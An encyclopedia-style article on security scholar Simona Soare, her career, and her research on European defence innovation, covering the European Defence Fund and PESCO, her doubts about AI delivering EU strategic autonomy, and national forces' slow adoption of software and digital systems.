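# Simona Soare on European defence innovation and emerging technologies

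## Soare's career and the European programmes she studies

Simona R. Soare is a security scholar and Professor of Strategy and Technology at Lancaster University in England. She studies how European states, the EU and NATO bring emerging and disruptive technologies into their armed forces. These technologies may change how wars are fought, and they include artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous vehicles, quantum computing and advanced sensors. The field is called defence innovation, and it covers adoption as well as invention, since an army has innovated only once its people use the new machine, software or way of working.

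Much of her writing concerns what happens after European governments and the EU pay for military research and prototypes. The armed forces often do not buy the result, or each force buys its own version and the versions cannot exchange data.

Soare has a background in both government and academia. She took her PhD at the National School for Political and Administrative Studies in Bucharest, taught international security there from 2008 to 2015, and worked as an analyst at the Romanian Ministry of Defence, according to the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) staff page, *United States security policy, transatlantic security, EU-NATO relations*. In 2015 she became security and defence adviser to a Vice-President of the European Parliament. That job ended in 2019 according to EUISS, but in 2020 according to *Simona R. Soare*, an author page at the cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct.

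While she held the adviser's job, Soare was the Parliament's delegate in the negotiations on the European Defence Fund (EDF) and the smaller programmes that preceded it. The EDF is the EU budget programme that co-finances joint defence research and development by firms and institutes from several states. Soare therefore helped to shape the system of European defence cooperation that she later criticised. It is hard to say how much of it is her work, because Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopted the final regulation in April 2021, after she had left the job, and her profile at EU Cyber Direct does not credit her with any particular clause.

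She worked on American security policy and EU-NATO relations at the EU Institute for Security Studies, the EU's foreign policy think tank, until the end of May 2021. She then moved to the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, where she wrote her studies of military software and digital spending, and later to Lancaster University. Her 2026 profile at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, *Dr Simona Soare*, lists her current posts. She is a senior associate fellow at RUSI and at the NATO Defence College in Rome, and she co-chairs two panels of NATO's Science and Technology Organisation, one on AI adoption and interoperability (the ability of different forces and systems to exchange data and operate together) and one on AI safety and assurance. Her Lancaster research covers AI safety and how people and AI systems work in teams. An older Lancaster University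 page, also titled *Dr Simona Soare*, lists her as Senior Lecturer.

### From a requirement to equipment in use

A piece of military equipment normally starts as a requirement, a written statement of something the forces need to do but cannot yet, such as clearing a harbour of mines without sending in divers. Researchers find out whether any technology could do the job. Engineers then design a product and build a prototype, which has to work in something like real operating conditions. The design then goes through tests, followed by qualification (evidence that it meets the requirement) and certification (a national authority's confirmation that it complies with the regulations).

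None of this gives soldiers new equipment. Before a system is "fielded", a defence ministry still has to sign a purchase contract, a factory has to produce the system in quantity, and the forces have to train operators, stock spare parts and connect it to the radios and databases they already have.

Projects tend to fail between the prototype and the purchase. By then the research money has run out, and procurement costs far more and comes from a different budget, which the ministry may have committed years earlier. The requirement may also have changed, or another company may already sell an adequate product. Even a good prototype is a weak competitor when buyers are worried about capacity and delivery times. *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026), a review by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, notes that many member states turned to non-European manufacturers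 in 2022 and 2023 because they thought European industry lacked capacity and took longer to deliver.

People in the field call this stretch the "valley of death", as does the European Commission's interim evaluation of the EDF, *The European Defence Fund* (2025). Some projects should end there, because a prototype is built partly to find out whether an idea is worth buying, and an army that bought every prototype would waste a lot of money. The problem is when nobody buys a working prototype that several forces need.

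### Who decides what in the EU

The EU has no army, and its member states command their own forces and choose their own equipment. The treaties preserve this arrangement by generally requiring ministers in the Council to decide defence policy unanimously and by barring the EU budget from paying for military operations.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can run the European Defence Fund (EDF) because the treaties let it support the competitiveness of European industry, which includes arms makers. The European Court of Auditors explains that the Commission may help states cooperate on research, development and production but may not set their defence priorities. Parliament has a full vote on industrial law but not on defence policy itself, which is how a parliamentary adviser came to take part in the EDF talks. Under this legal basis, the EDF funds companies and institutes, but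 ministries outside the Commission's control make the decision that determines whether their work was useful.

The European Defence Agency (EDA), founded in 2004, works for the member states through the Council. It helps them identify military needs and find partners. Since 2008 it has kept a capability development plan, a shared assessment of what European forces lack. The 2023 version lists 22 priorities. The agency also runs a two-year review of national defence plans to spot possible joint projects. It cannot order a state to act on the plan or the review, and it is only an observer on the committee that oversees the European Defence Fund (EDF).

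Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO) is a framework for joint defence projects that includes every EU state except Malta. Joining is voluntary, but members make binding commitments to raise defence spending, harmonise their requirements and pool resources, according to the European Defence Agency's *EU agrees 11 more PESCO projects, looks to next phase* (2025). Members launched 83 projects between 2018 and 2025, but they are not obliged to finish them. The Council of the European Union recorded in 2025 that the members of a project to upgrade the Tiger attack helicopter had decided to close it.

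The EU has nobody who can tell a member state what to build. NATO has a planning process that works from common scenarios and allocates the capabilities its members must provide. The European Court of Auditors found that EU planning is mostly bottom-up, with each state identifying its own needs, and warned that this can lead to duplicated spending and gaps that nobody fills. This is one source of fragmentation, the word Soare and many others use for parallel national or institutional efforts that do not share requirements, data or standards.

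In 2021 the member states bought about 18 per cent of their defence equipment together, against the 35 per cent benchmark they set in 2007. The joint share of spending on defence research and technology was 7 per cent, against a benchmark of 20 per cent. Newer figures for joint purchasing are patchy because the states have not given the EDA complete data since 2022.

### An imaginary drone

Suppose Finland, Portugal and Romania all want a small reconnaissance drone that can find its way when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The rules that would apply to this invented project are real.

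The three ministries first agree on how far the drone must fly, what its cameras must be able to see and which radios it must work with. They then propose it as a PESCO project. The EU's foreign policy chief, the High Representative, makes a recommendation on the proposals, and the Council decides which ones join the list. The drone project now has official standing and help from a secretariat that includes the EDA, but no EU money yet.

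Companies, universities and research institutes apply to the European Defence Fund (EDF), rather than armed forces. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which established the fund, normally requires a consortium to have at least three organisations from three different member states or associated countries. Norway takes part as an associated country, and a December 2025 amendment added Ukraine, whose firms can receive money once an association agreement takes effect. Participants must have their management and the facilities they use for the project in member states or associated countries. A Finnish subsidiary of an American company could join only if Finland approved guarantees that the parent could not block the work, see sensitive information or control the results.

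Three is the legal minimum, and real consortia are much larger. The European Commission puts the average at 19 participants from eight countries.

The consortium answers a competitive call, and the Commission makes the award after independent experts have assessed the bids. A committee of national representatives votes on the decision, so the states do have a say in who gets the money. A research grant, perhaps for software that compares camera images with stored maps, can cover all eligible costs. Building the drone takes a development grant, and there the share depends on the activity. With made-up costs that add up to €60 million, the ceilings work out like this:

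| Activity | Cost | Basic EDF ceiling | With PESCO bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | €10 million | 100% (€10 million) | 100% (€10 million) |
| Prototype | €40 million | 20% (€8 million) | 30% (€12 million) |
| Testing, qualification and certification | €10 million | 80% (€8 million) | 90% (€9 million) |
| Total | €60 million | €26 million | €31 million |

Under the regulation, the PESCO bonus adds ten percentage points to the funding rate, which raises the grant for a prototype by half. The European Defence Agency calls it a 10 per cent bonus in *More PESCO projects enter delivery phase, report shows* (2026), which understates its effect. Of the 74 PESCO projects now running, 30 are linked to the EDF.

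Smaller firms bring further bonuses. If a small Estonian software company did a tenth of the prototype work, and none of the larger recipients were in Estonia, the ceiling could rise by another 20 points. Giving at least 15 per cent of the work to mid-sized firms (up to 3,000 staff) could add ten more. The bonuses together cannot exceed 35 points, however, so the EDF normally pays no more than 55 per cent of a prototype's cost. The December 2025 amendment made one exception. A state can transfer EU money allotted to it under other programmes, such as regional development, to the fund, and that money can cover all the eligible costs. Without such a transfer, the imaginary drone's prototype gets €22 million at most, and the three governments or the companies have to pay the other €18 million.

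The people who designed the fund wanted governments to put in their own money because they thought a ministry that had paid for part of a prototype would want to buy the product. But the European Commission found that some projects still lacked full co-financing several years after they had started, which caused serious delays. Governments told the Commission that they struggled to agree on memoranda of understanding and on who would have the right to use the results.

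Before the EDF will support a prototype, the regulation also requires the consortium to produce documents from national authorities showing that at least two states "intend to procure the final product or use the technology" in a coordinated way, and that the states involved have agreed common technical specifications. Finland and Romania could supply those documents in good faith without placing an order. The documents don't have to specify a quantity, price or delivery date, and "use the technology" is a looser commitment than buying a drone.

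The grant is an agreement between the Commission and the consortium, so no army is obliged to buy the drone. Under the regulation's rules for development projects, the EU cannot own the finished drone. The EDF cannot pay for a production run either, because the regulation's definition of development excludes weapons production. If Romania's next government prefers a drone already on sale abroad, it can buy that one instead, leaving the consortium with a certified prototype but without Romania as a customer.

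If the three governments go ahead, they can place the order through an intergovernmental body such as OCCAR, the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation, or let one country's procurement agency buy for all of them. Eurodrone, a far larger surveillance aircraft, is a real example. It is a PESCO project with EDF support, and its member states run it through OCCAR.

Armed forces have adopted technology from some EU-funded projects. Mine-hunting technology from two of them went aboard a new class of twelve ships that the Belgian and Dutch navies bought together. It surely helped that the two navies were already paying for the ships. Ukrainian forces use an unmanned ground vehicle from another EU-funded project, iMUGS, to clear minefields and evacuate the wounded.

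These cases are encouraging, but they come from the European Commission's evaluation of its own programme, and iMUGS dates from one of the EDF's precursors. When the evaluation came out in June 2025, no EDF project had finished. Half of the member states the Commission consulted said they were already buying results from the EDF or its precursors, or were likely to do so soon, so the figure combines actual and expected purchases. The rest thought it was too early to tell. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), highlighted the evaluation's warning that the fund's long-term potential is at risk without simpler procedures, stable co-financing and closer links to national planning.

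Cooperation outside the EU's schemes can fail in much the same way. In June 2026 France, Germany and Spain abandoned the Future Combat Air System, their joint fighter programme, after long disputes between the French and German governments and between the two main companies, Dassault and Airbus. The *EU Defence Series*, from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, treats the collapse as a case of national interests overriding political intent.

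### Main publications

RUSI and Lancaster University list these among her works:

- May 2019: *Understanding the Strategic Implications of the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*, with Joe Burton (conference paper, NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence)
- October 2020: *Turning the Tide: How to Rescue Transatlantic Relations*, as editor (EU Institute for Security Studies)
- November 2020: *Emerging Technologies and International Security: Machines, the State, and War*, edited with Reuben Steff and Joe Burton (Routledge)
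- November 2021: *Leading Edge: Key Drivers of Defence Innovation and the Future of Operational Advantage*, with Fabrice Pothier (IISS)
- February 2023: *Software-defined Defence: Algorithms at War* (IISS)
- March 2023: *European Military AI: Why Regional Approaches Are Lagging Behind* (Routledge)
- May 2023: *Algorithmic Power? The Role of Artificial Intelligence in European Strategic Autonomy* (Routledge)
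- August 2023: *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU* (IISS)

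## 2020 to 2023: why Soare doubts that AI will make Europe strategically autonomous

Strategic autonomy is the EU's aim of being able to act alone in security and defence when necessary, and with partners where possible. European leaders often link it to technology, reasoning that a Europe with its own AI would depend less on the United States and China. Soare agrees that Europe needs the technology but doubts that it would make European governments much more able to act. She argues this most fully in the book chapter *Algorithmic Power?* (2023). She interviewed EU officials for it between November 2019 and December 2021, so most of her evidence predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

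### Her earlier work on military AI

In March 2020 Soare worried mainly that Europe would fall behind the United States, its most important ally. Her EUISS brief, *Digital Divide?*, examined the Pentagon's 2019 AI strategy and concluded that Europe still had to cooperate with the United States on digital modernisation, partly because America's commitment to defend Europe depends on their forces being able to work together. Seven of the 27 EU countries accounted for 90 per cent of European defence research and development in AI. She feared that a few allies would field advanced systems and the rest would come to depend on them. American AI programmes ran for less than two years, while the few PESCO projects involving AI had no delivery deadline.

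The brief also contains an early version of Soare's later argument that economic and technological strength is hard to turn into military power. She saw a sign of this in the Pentagon's effort to build a store of algorithms and data for all the armed services to share. A dispute over a $10 billion cloud contract delayed it, even though the Pentagon had plenty of money and access to the world's leading technology companies.

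In *European Defence and AI* (2021), a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, Soare found that European armies mostly used AI to improve equipment they already had or were already developing. Her examples were France's SCORPION programme for army vehicles and a German-Dutch battlefield communications network, both upgrades of efforts that had run for a decade or longer. She thought such gradual change did not fit the EU's ambition to lead the world in new technologies. France was the only member state with an AI strategy specifically for defence, and she warned that separate national projects could produce systems unable to work together.

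In *European Military AI* (2023), which put Europe in a global comparison, Soare argued that people often underestimate or neglect Europe's part in the race between the United States and China, or treat it as a "third way". She later cited this work for the finding that 20 EU member states had national AI strategies or plans by July 2021. Most governments had therefore thought about AI in general, but very few had decided how their armed forces should use it.

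### Four kinds of autonomy and four reasons for doubt

In *Algorithmic Power?* Soare divides strategic autonomy into four parts, which makes it possible to ask what AI would contribute to each.

| Kind of autonomy | What Europeans would be able to do | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | Develop and control critical defence technologies, with secure supplies | European systems in place of imported ones |
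| Decision-making | Define their interests, analyse data and decide independently of other powers | Faster analysis of satellite images and other intelligence |
| Operational | Launch and sustain military operations without American or NATO support | A shared picture of the battlefield, better maintenance, automated cyber defence |
| Partnerships | Cooperate with allies while remaining able to act without them | Joint work with NATO on AI for cyber defence |

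She concludes that AI in defence is a "distraction", because it makes European defence more complicated without adding much autonomy. She gives four reasons.

The EU had no common strategy for using AI in military operations, and no plans to write one. It also had no regular assessment, based on European intelligence, of what its rivals were doing with military AI. Without either, it is hard to say what advantage a new system should provide and against which rivals.

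Europe also lacked many of the forces that AI is supposed to improve. In 1999 EU governments set a goal of creating a corps-sized force that could deploy within 60 days and stay in the field for up to a year, but they never met it. They did create the EU Battlegroups, of roughly 1,500 troops each, but had never sent one on an operation. The force of 5,000 under discussion in 2021 was smaller than the American contingent that secured Kabul airport that August. Europe's technology industry also had gaps. The largest European cloud provider earned less than 1 per cent of cloud revenues in Europe, and no European chipmaker could match the most advanced chips from Taiwan and South Korea.

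EU decision-making is badly suited to AI, in Soare's view, because software can supply information but cannot supply agreement among governments.

Her last reason is that some constraints on Europe come from outside. China supplies antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and electro-optical systems. Foreign companies provide much of Europe's digital infrastructure, and rivalry between the United States and China could split the internet into two spheres of influence. Soare argues that these constraints would persist even if Europe had good AI of its own. That is true of antimony, but much less so of foreign cloud providers, which European ones could replace. She concedes elsewhere in the chapter that developing European AI for defence can reduce dependence on outsiders.

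### Three lines of effort

The EU was already doing a good deal of work on military AI. Soare divides it into political, technical and operational efforts and finds them poorly coordinated.

The political work took place mainly in the Council and the European Parliament. A high-level consultation under Finland's Council presidency in August 2019 led to two parallel processes, one at the European Defence Agency (EDA) to raise awareness of AI and one in the EU Military Staff to digitalise the armed forces. In 2020 Germany proposed common rules for the responsible military use of AI, but other member states opposed this, and the proposal produced no results. Parliament kept calling for strict regulation of autonomous weapons, or even a ban.

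The EDA wrote an action plan and a research agenda and identified more than 50 technological building blocks relevant to AI. The European Commission prepared a roadmap on critical technologies for security and defence. Commission officials who supported the roadmap admitted to Soare that they had no long-term view of how useful it would be.

The EU Military Staff was responsible for the operational work and saw AI as a way to connect sensors, forces and commanders. They expected the greatest benefits in surveillance and cyber defence. Soare criticises them for treating AI as an accessory to existing equipment and not developing new ideas about how to fight with it.

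Her most specific criticism is that no coherent strategy connected the capabilities developed in PESCO and European Defence Fund (EDF) projects to EU doctrine, the agreed guidance on how forces should operate. She also criticises the lack of clear measures of whether the projects made forces more capable or better able to work together. A consortium could deliver an excellent program for recognising vehicles in drone footage without anyone having decided which EU force would use it, or in what kind of operation. Afterwards, nobody would have a figure to check, such as how many national units could receive its output within a minute. Soare notes that member states cover these matters in their own planning, but in very different ways.

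Besliu (2026) reported in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that no single EU institution has the authority to track EDF-funded AI systems after their projects end.

### Maintenance records that states will not share

Maintenance ought to be one of the easier uses of AI in defence. Software searches sensor readings and repair records for patterns that preceded past breakdowns, to identify which parts mechanics should replace before they fail. It needs many examples to learn those patterns, and a small fleet provides few. If five European states each fly 20 helicopters of the same model, and each fleet suffers a particular gearbox fault once a year, then after four years each state has four examples, while the five together have 20.

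A government may not want to solve this by pooling its records with allies, because the records may also show how many of its helicopters can currently fly and which units have been flying most. EDA officials told Soare in late 2019 that states still could not pool data in common "data lakes" for EU missions. Security concerns would also prevent states from taking their own AI maintenance systems on such missions. Soare attributes the problem to a lack of trust, though she thought better satellite communications might eventually help with deployment.

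The United States has an advantage because one defence department owns the whole fleet. In her 2020 brief, Soare cited an estimate that predicting faults across all US Air Force aircraft would save $3 billion to $5 billion a year.

This example supports her argument well, even though the interviews are now seven years old. A better algorithm would not persuade a government to hand over its records. Engineers can train a shared model without moving the raw data out of each country, which may make governments less reluctant to take part. But the states would still have to record faults in the same way and trust a model that others had helped to build.

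### A warning that ministers disagree about

Suppose the AI works perfectly. It compares satellite images with intercepted signals and warns that a hostile army will cross a border in ten days. Ministers will want to know whose data and whose algorithm produced the warning, and some have much better intelligence services than others to check it with. Even if they all believe it, one government may want to send troops while another wants to negotiate, and the Council normally has to be unanimous.

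Reformers have proposed two ways around this. Ministers could decide by qualified majority, or they could use Article 44 of the EU treaty, which allows the Council to entrust a mission to a group of willing states. Either might speed up a decision, but Soare finds it unclear how AI would fit into them. She writes that AI can reveal a pattern in Russian or Chinese behaviour, but that it does not remove the differences between national policies towards those countries and "cannot generate or replace political will to act".

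She is right about that, but the warning could still add to autonomy. Her own definition of decision-making autonomy includes collecting and analysing data independently of other powers, which a European warning system would do even if ministers then failed to act. It might also help them agree. Soare warned in 2020 that unequal access to AI-generated information could slow NATO's decisions, which suggests that more equal access could speed them up.

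### When duplication does no harm

Soare criticises fragmentation, but she doesn't oppose all duplication in research. Discussing the new innovation bodies at the EU and NATO, she observed that fears of duplication were widespread, but that there was little evidence of "why duplication in research and innovation is necessarily problematic".

She does not develop the point, but it is sensible. If nobody knows the best way to detect small drones by sound, two teams trying different methods are more likely to find it than one. A problem arises if two armies buy the two systems and neither can send a drone's position to the other. She therefore objects to fragmentation mainly because it produces results that cannot work together. The number of research projects matters much less, unless there are so many that none has enough money to finish.

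### Whether AI distracts from anything

Soare makes a convincing case that AI is not enough to give Europe strategic autonomy. Calling AI a distraction is a stronger claim, because it means that AI takes money, people or political attention away from something that would help more. She doesn't show this. Evidence for it might include a defence budget in which AI spending grew at the expense of ammunition, or officials who put off work on an EU military headquarters because they were busy writing AI strategies.

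If anything, her earlier figures suggest the opposite. In 2021 she reported that European purchases of military equipment were increasing, while spending on joint research and technology in 2019 was about 31 per cent of its 2007 level. In 2020 she described European states as still focused on filling expensive, long-standing gaps in their forces. AI doesn't seem to have been crowding out conventional equipment. Her claim is more plausible for officials' time, given how many plans, glossaries and roadmaps they produced, but we don't know what they would have done instead.

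The claim also shifts during the chapter. Soare first treats the adoption of AI in defence as itself a distraction. Later, she writes that AI will remain a distraction unless political and military leaders agree on how to use it for military advantage. In the conclusion, the distraction is a "techno-centric" strategic autonomy, which relies on technology to solve political problems. The later versions are much easier to defend. They are also compatible with spending more on military AI, and Soare says she did not mean to discourage the EU from adopting it.

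### The AI Act's military exemption

Soare thought European politicians were too preoccupied with rules. In her view, they were putting a "normative glass ceiling on innovation" by trying to limit autonomous weapons without considering the effect on future military advantage. She presented the EU's AI Act, then a proposal, as part of an attempt to lead the world through regulation.

The Act entered into force in August 2024. The text published by the Council of the European Union excludes AI systems used for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company, on the grounds that public international law is a more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. According to the legal site Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled the exemption in the final stages of their talks and limited it to systems used "exclusively" for those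 purposes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed other parts of the article on the Act's scope in July 2026 but did not change the exemption.

The Act therefore does not apply to a targeting program made only for an army, or to an army's use of a civilian translation program. It covers a surveillance program that a company sells to both armies and police forces, although the armies remain free to use it. If a police force borrows a purely military system, even temporarily, the police have to make sure it complies.

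So the EU's main AI law cannot be holding back purely military systems. But Soare also complained about Parliament's position on autonomous weapons and the policies of individual member states, neither of which the exemption changes.

Other critics think the EU regulates military AI too little. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that checks on a military system start too late if they begin when it enters civilian use, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data and trained the model. But Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify argued that military AI is already governed, because defence systems have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards.

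### The case for European military software

In 2026 the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, published two essays by its fellows that put much more weight on technology than Soare does. ECFR's *Code, clouds, satellite* proposes that Europe may depend on allies for things it can replace, but "never for what can be switched off". By this rule, Europeans should control their own mission software, encrypted data links, defence cloud and computing power for AI. They can still buy American fighter jets and Patriot air-defence systems if the contracts guarantee supplies and Washington cannot disable the software.

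The other essay, ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal*, gives an example that challenges Soare's argument. Britain and France gave Ukraine Storm Shadow/SCALP cruise missiles, but at first Ukraine could not use them against targets inside Russia. The mission-planning software and data fell under American export rules, so Washington had to approve. Both European governments were willing to send the missiles, but dependence on American software and data still restricted what Ukraine could do with them, so it is hard to call technology secondary in this case. The example concerns software and data in general, rather than AI, but a foreign veto over an AI system that helped to command an entire army would presumably matter even more.

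Ukraine's own command system, Delta, shows what Europe might gain. NATO's Link 16 network dates from when computers were much weaker, and it carries only limited information, such as targets a radar has already identified. Each radar discards the faint echoes it cannot identify. Delta can take in raw data from many kinds of sensor, and software that combines several faint echoes may find a target that no single radar could detect.

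Ukraine, though, is one state whose armed forces share one digital architecture. EU countries use different command systems, and sometimes a country's army, navy and air force do too. The ECFR essays call for EU-level funding, binding requirements for interoperability, and an end to the institutional barriers between countries and services. Meeting those demands would require the political agreement that Soare found lacking.

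Europe could adopt American software instead, as Washington would like. The US Air Force offers a nominally open-source system for operating drones from different manufacturers, but it manages the updates itself, and developers at two European drone companies said they could not see substantial parts of the code. The second ECFR essay favours a NATO system managed by an independent multinational body, with code that every participating government can inspect. If the United States refused, the EU would build its own with Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine.

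In 2020 Soare favoured close cooperation with Washington, but this has become harder to put into practice. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara (2026) writes that the main barriers include unpredictable American policy, European positions on China, and Washington's limited willingness to accommodate European interests.

The ECFR essay accepts that European autonomy would be expensive but gives no estimate. In 2020 Soare cited a figure of $30 billion to $50 billion a year for a decade to close Europe's digital and capability gaps, which was more than EU members spent on all defence research and development. A shared command system would be only part of that cost, and it would not change who makes the political decisions. If the Storm Shadow missiles had used European software, Ukraine might not have needed Washington's permission to fire them into Russia, but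 it would still have needed the consent of London and Paris.

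## 2021 to 2023: how European armed forces adopt software and digital systems

At the IISS, Soare turned from the EU's ambitions to the national forces and ministries that would have to use the technology. In her three reports there, she examines why European armed forces take so long to adopt software and data systems that private companies have had for years. She attributes the delay mostly to contracts, budgets and habits, and only occasionally to engineering.

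Soare and Fabrice Pothier wrote *Leading Edge* (2021), which compares defence innovation in the United States, China, Britain, France and Germany. According to *Beyond the Battlefield*, an online summary of the report, the countries differ in how threatened they feel, how much political and public support innovation has, and how they organise and invest in it. The United States funded both gradual improvements and riskier breakthroughs, while European governments mostly upgraded old equipment to fill gaps quickly. The summary also warns against judging innovation by research budgets or patents.

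### What software-defined defence means

Software controlled 8 per cent of the functions of the F-4 fighter in 1960, 45 per cent of the F-16's in 1982 and 80 per cent of the F-22's in 2000. In *Software-defined Defence* (2023), Soare, Singh and Nouwens argue that armed forces should organise themselves around this change. They want designers to separate software from hardware, sensors from weapons, and data from the program that collected it, and then connect them all in a network.

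A smartphone already works roughly like this, because its owner can install a new program without buying a new phone. The report borrows the idea of a "TankOS", a common operating system for tanks, from two American writers. Such a system would let an army send better drone-spotting software to all its tanks at once. The report found no sign in 2023 that one was coming.

They give software-defined defence four foundations:

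- Software improves faster than hardware. An update can add a function in weeks or months, while new military hardware may take a decade to have a similar effect.
- Many systems must be able to use the same data. One French observation satellite takes more than 1,000 high-resolution pictures a day, and human analysts can process 5 per cent of them at most.
- Software is part of the weapon, so engineers have to consider it from the earliest design instead of adding it after they have settled the hardware.
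- People still set the goals. A Reaper drone needs more than 100 operational and logistics staff, and the authors want one person to be able to direct several machines at once.

Soare and colleagues also give 1,700 lines of code for the F-22's avionics and 24,000 for the F-35's, a fourteenfold increase. Both figures are almost certainly in thousands, because a program of 1,700 lines would fill only about 30 printed pages, too few to run a stealth fighter's avionics.

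### Why hardware-style procurement slows software

Defence ministries usually buy software by the "waterfall" method, finishing each phase (requirements, design, building, testing and release) before starting the next. This is a sensible way to buy a ship, because changing the hull after the yard has cut the steel is very expensive. "Agile" developers instead release a limited version early, watch people use it and keep improving it in small increments.

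Suppose an army wants software that recognises enemy drones by their radio signals. Under the waterfall method, officials might spend two years on the requirements and another three on the contract, development and tests, even though the enemy can change frequencies in an afternoon. An agile team would give operators a rough version, find out which drones it missed and send a correction two weeks later. That speed matters in Ukraine, where, Soare notes, some technical solutions last only a few weeks before the enemy counters them.

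Private technology companies release new software every two weeks to three months on average. Soare and colleagues write that software maintenance and development in defence take more than three years and often only correct faults in the old code. Three upgrades to the F-22 took twelve years instead of the planned five, and the projected cost doubled.

Hardware and contracts also make military software hard to change. Engineers write most of it for one piece of hardware, so changing the code may mean changing the hardware too, and the supplier often owns the code. A single company designed and built the mission computers for the Harrier, Hornet and Growler aircraft, and it released three software versions in ten years. Agile development also depends on letting soldiers decide what a program should do, and senior officers and politicians are uncomfortable with that.

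Programmes that adopt the agile label often still deliver software slowly. More than half of the Pentagon's major unclassified programmes used agile or similar methods in 2021–22, but fewer than a third of those delivered new functions more often than every six months. Some of the delay is justified, because a fault in a missile's fire control can kill people, and Soare and her co-authors accept that such software needs different testing from payroll software. They don't separate the time needed for testing from the time lost to bureaucracy, so it is hard to know how much faster a well-run ministry could go.

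Their best example of the consequences comes from Germany. During a NATO demonstration in 2019, units of the 9th Armoured Demonstration Brigade could not share data with each other because their IT and command systems were incompatible. Digital command did not work above company level, which is usually 100 to 200 soldiers. Troops sent reconnaissance data over their own unsecured mobile phones instead. They take the case from the annual report of the German parliament's commissioner for the armed forces.

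This fragmentation occurred within a single German army brigade, with no foreign ally involved. The US military has fragmented systems too. Its F-22 and F-35 have incompatible data links, and the US Air Force eventually dropped the F-22 from its new command network because of data-sharing problems.

### Britain: a central office with limited authority

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a central organisation, Defence Digital, to connect its forces. It is building a "Digital Backbone", which is a common network with shared standards, and a "Digital Foundry" that produces software and data analysis. The Defence and Security Accelerator looks for inventions by running competitions for companies, and the army, navy and air force look for them through their own experimental programmes.

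The ministry spent £4.4 billion on digital systems in 2021–22, but 47 per cent of that went on upgrading and replacing three core systems. Defence Digital expected £658 million for the first four years of its transformation plans but had £410 million when they began, so it postponed important projects. *The British Case*, a paper in *Defence Innovation* (2021), published by the French think tank IRIS, similarly found that the government wanted significant changes for "modest sums of money".

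Reorganisations can also end good projects. The Royal Navy's NELSON programme was increasingly successful at releasing software regularly, but the navy scrapped it in 2021 and later began building a new software house.

Britain had not solved these problems by 2025. *European Digital Defence Priorities in an Uncertain World* (Sylvia, 2025), a RUSI study based on 39 anonymous interviews, found that Defence Digital still lacked the budgetary and organisational authority to carry out its strategy. The replacement for the ministry's main networks was several years late, and one senior official had heard at least six different descriptions of what it would be. Some operators still used Windows 98. Sylvia also found that Britain had highly capable technology, including AI more advanced than most of Europe's, but that the ministry struggled to extend it beyond the teams that first used it.

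### France: close to the buyers, slow to sign

President Macron established the Defence Innovation Agency in 2018 under the armaments directorate, which handles French procurement, so French innovators work close to the people who buy equipment. By the time of the IISS report, the agency had committed €1.4 billion to 454 projects, but Soare and colleagues found no public evidence that the armed forces had adopted the results of any of them. The agency was supposed to sign contracts within 90 days, but in 2020 and 2021 signing one took well over nine months.

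The ministry left more than €100 million of its innovation budget unspent in 2022, so lack of money was not the immediate obstacle. Projects did best when they belonged to a big equipment programme. In 2021 more than 95 per cent of French innovation projects in fields such as AI and data science were linked to one, and ideas without such a sponsor risked losing priority. But sponsored projects are also at risk if their programme ends. The Future Combat Air System, one of these programmes, has since been abandoned, so work that depended on it needs another customer.

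A separate Digital Defence Agency manages ARTEMIS, a French system for storing and analysing large amounts of military data. The programme began in 2017 with competing designs and early contact with users. Atos and Thales reached the second phase, then formed a joint company that became the sole main contractor. The first phase cost €6 million and the second €50 million. About €300 million was under discussion for the third, which should bring the system to the whole ministry by 2028. An interim version was in use by 2023. Soare and her co-authors doubted that ARTEMIS was truly agile, partly because nobody had explained how the ministry would pay for upgrades and add new functions.

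Sylvia was more complimentary, judging that France had extended digital systems across its forces better than the other countries he studied. He attributed this largely to France's willingness to accept 70 to 80 per cent of the ideal capability if the system met the requirement. But France had also spent more than twelve years and €1 billion on an information system meant to replace 17 others, and some officials and companies doubted that it would connect everything as promised.

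### Germany: a thousand projects

Germany's Cyber Innovation Hub has developed travel and health applications for the armed forces in six months or less. It had €10 million a year for 70 projects, or about €140,000 each including overheads, which is enough to build a useful application but not to connect an army. Soare and colleagues thought the hub had capable people but too little money, influence and contact with users. Long procurement and certification procedures would probably have kept it from fielding combat software as quickly.

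Germany's defence ministry had more than 1,000 digitalisation projects, many of which faced long legal and bureaucratic delays. It planned to build "islands" and connect them later. For the land forces, it would start with a battle group of about 1,500 people and 800 vehicles. The authors concluded that Germany was further from software-defined defence than any other country they examined.

By 2025 the description needed some qualification. Sylvia credited Germany with mature digital systems for running the ministry and its administration. But Germany struggled to connect them to the systems that troops use on operations, and to connect the army, navy and air force to each other.

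### What Europeans spent in 2022–23

In *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU*, Soare (2023) widened the subject from software to entire defence organisations. She distinguishes digitisation, which turns paper records into digital files, from digitalisation, which reorganises an institution around data that people can find, trust and share. For example, a brigade that emails a weekly spreadsheet of its working tanks has digitised its records, whereas digitalisation would let a commander see the current number for every brigade at once.

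Many European forces had not got that far. When EU governments organised joint purchases to replace ammunition they had given to Ukraine, they struggled to report quickly how much they had left.

Soare also estimated what six European countries and the United States spent on digital capabilities, including cyber security:

| Country | Defence budget ($ billion) | Digital spending ($ billion) | Digital share of budget |
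|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 64.5 | 5.3 | 8.3% |
| France | 46.7 | 2.8–3.2 | 6.0–6.8% |
| Germany | 53.2 | 1.1–1.4 | 2.0–2.6% |
| Netherlands | 16.8 | 0.6–1.1 | 3.6–6.0% |
| Italy | 27.6 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.9–1.8% |
| Spain | 13.6 | 0.06 | 0.4% |
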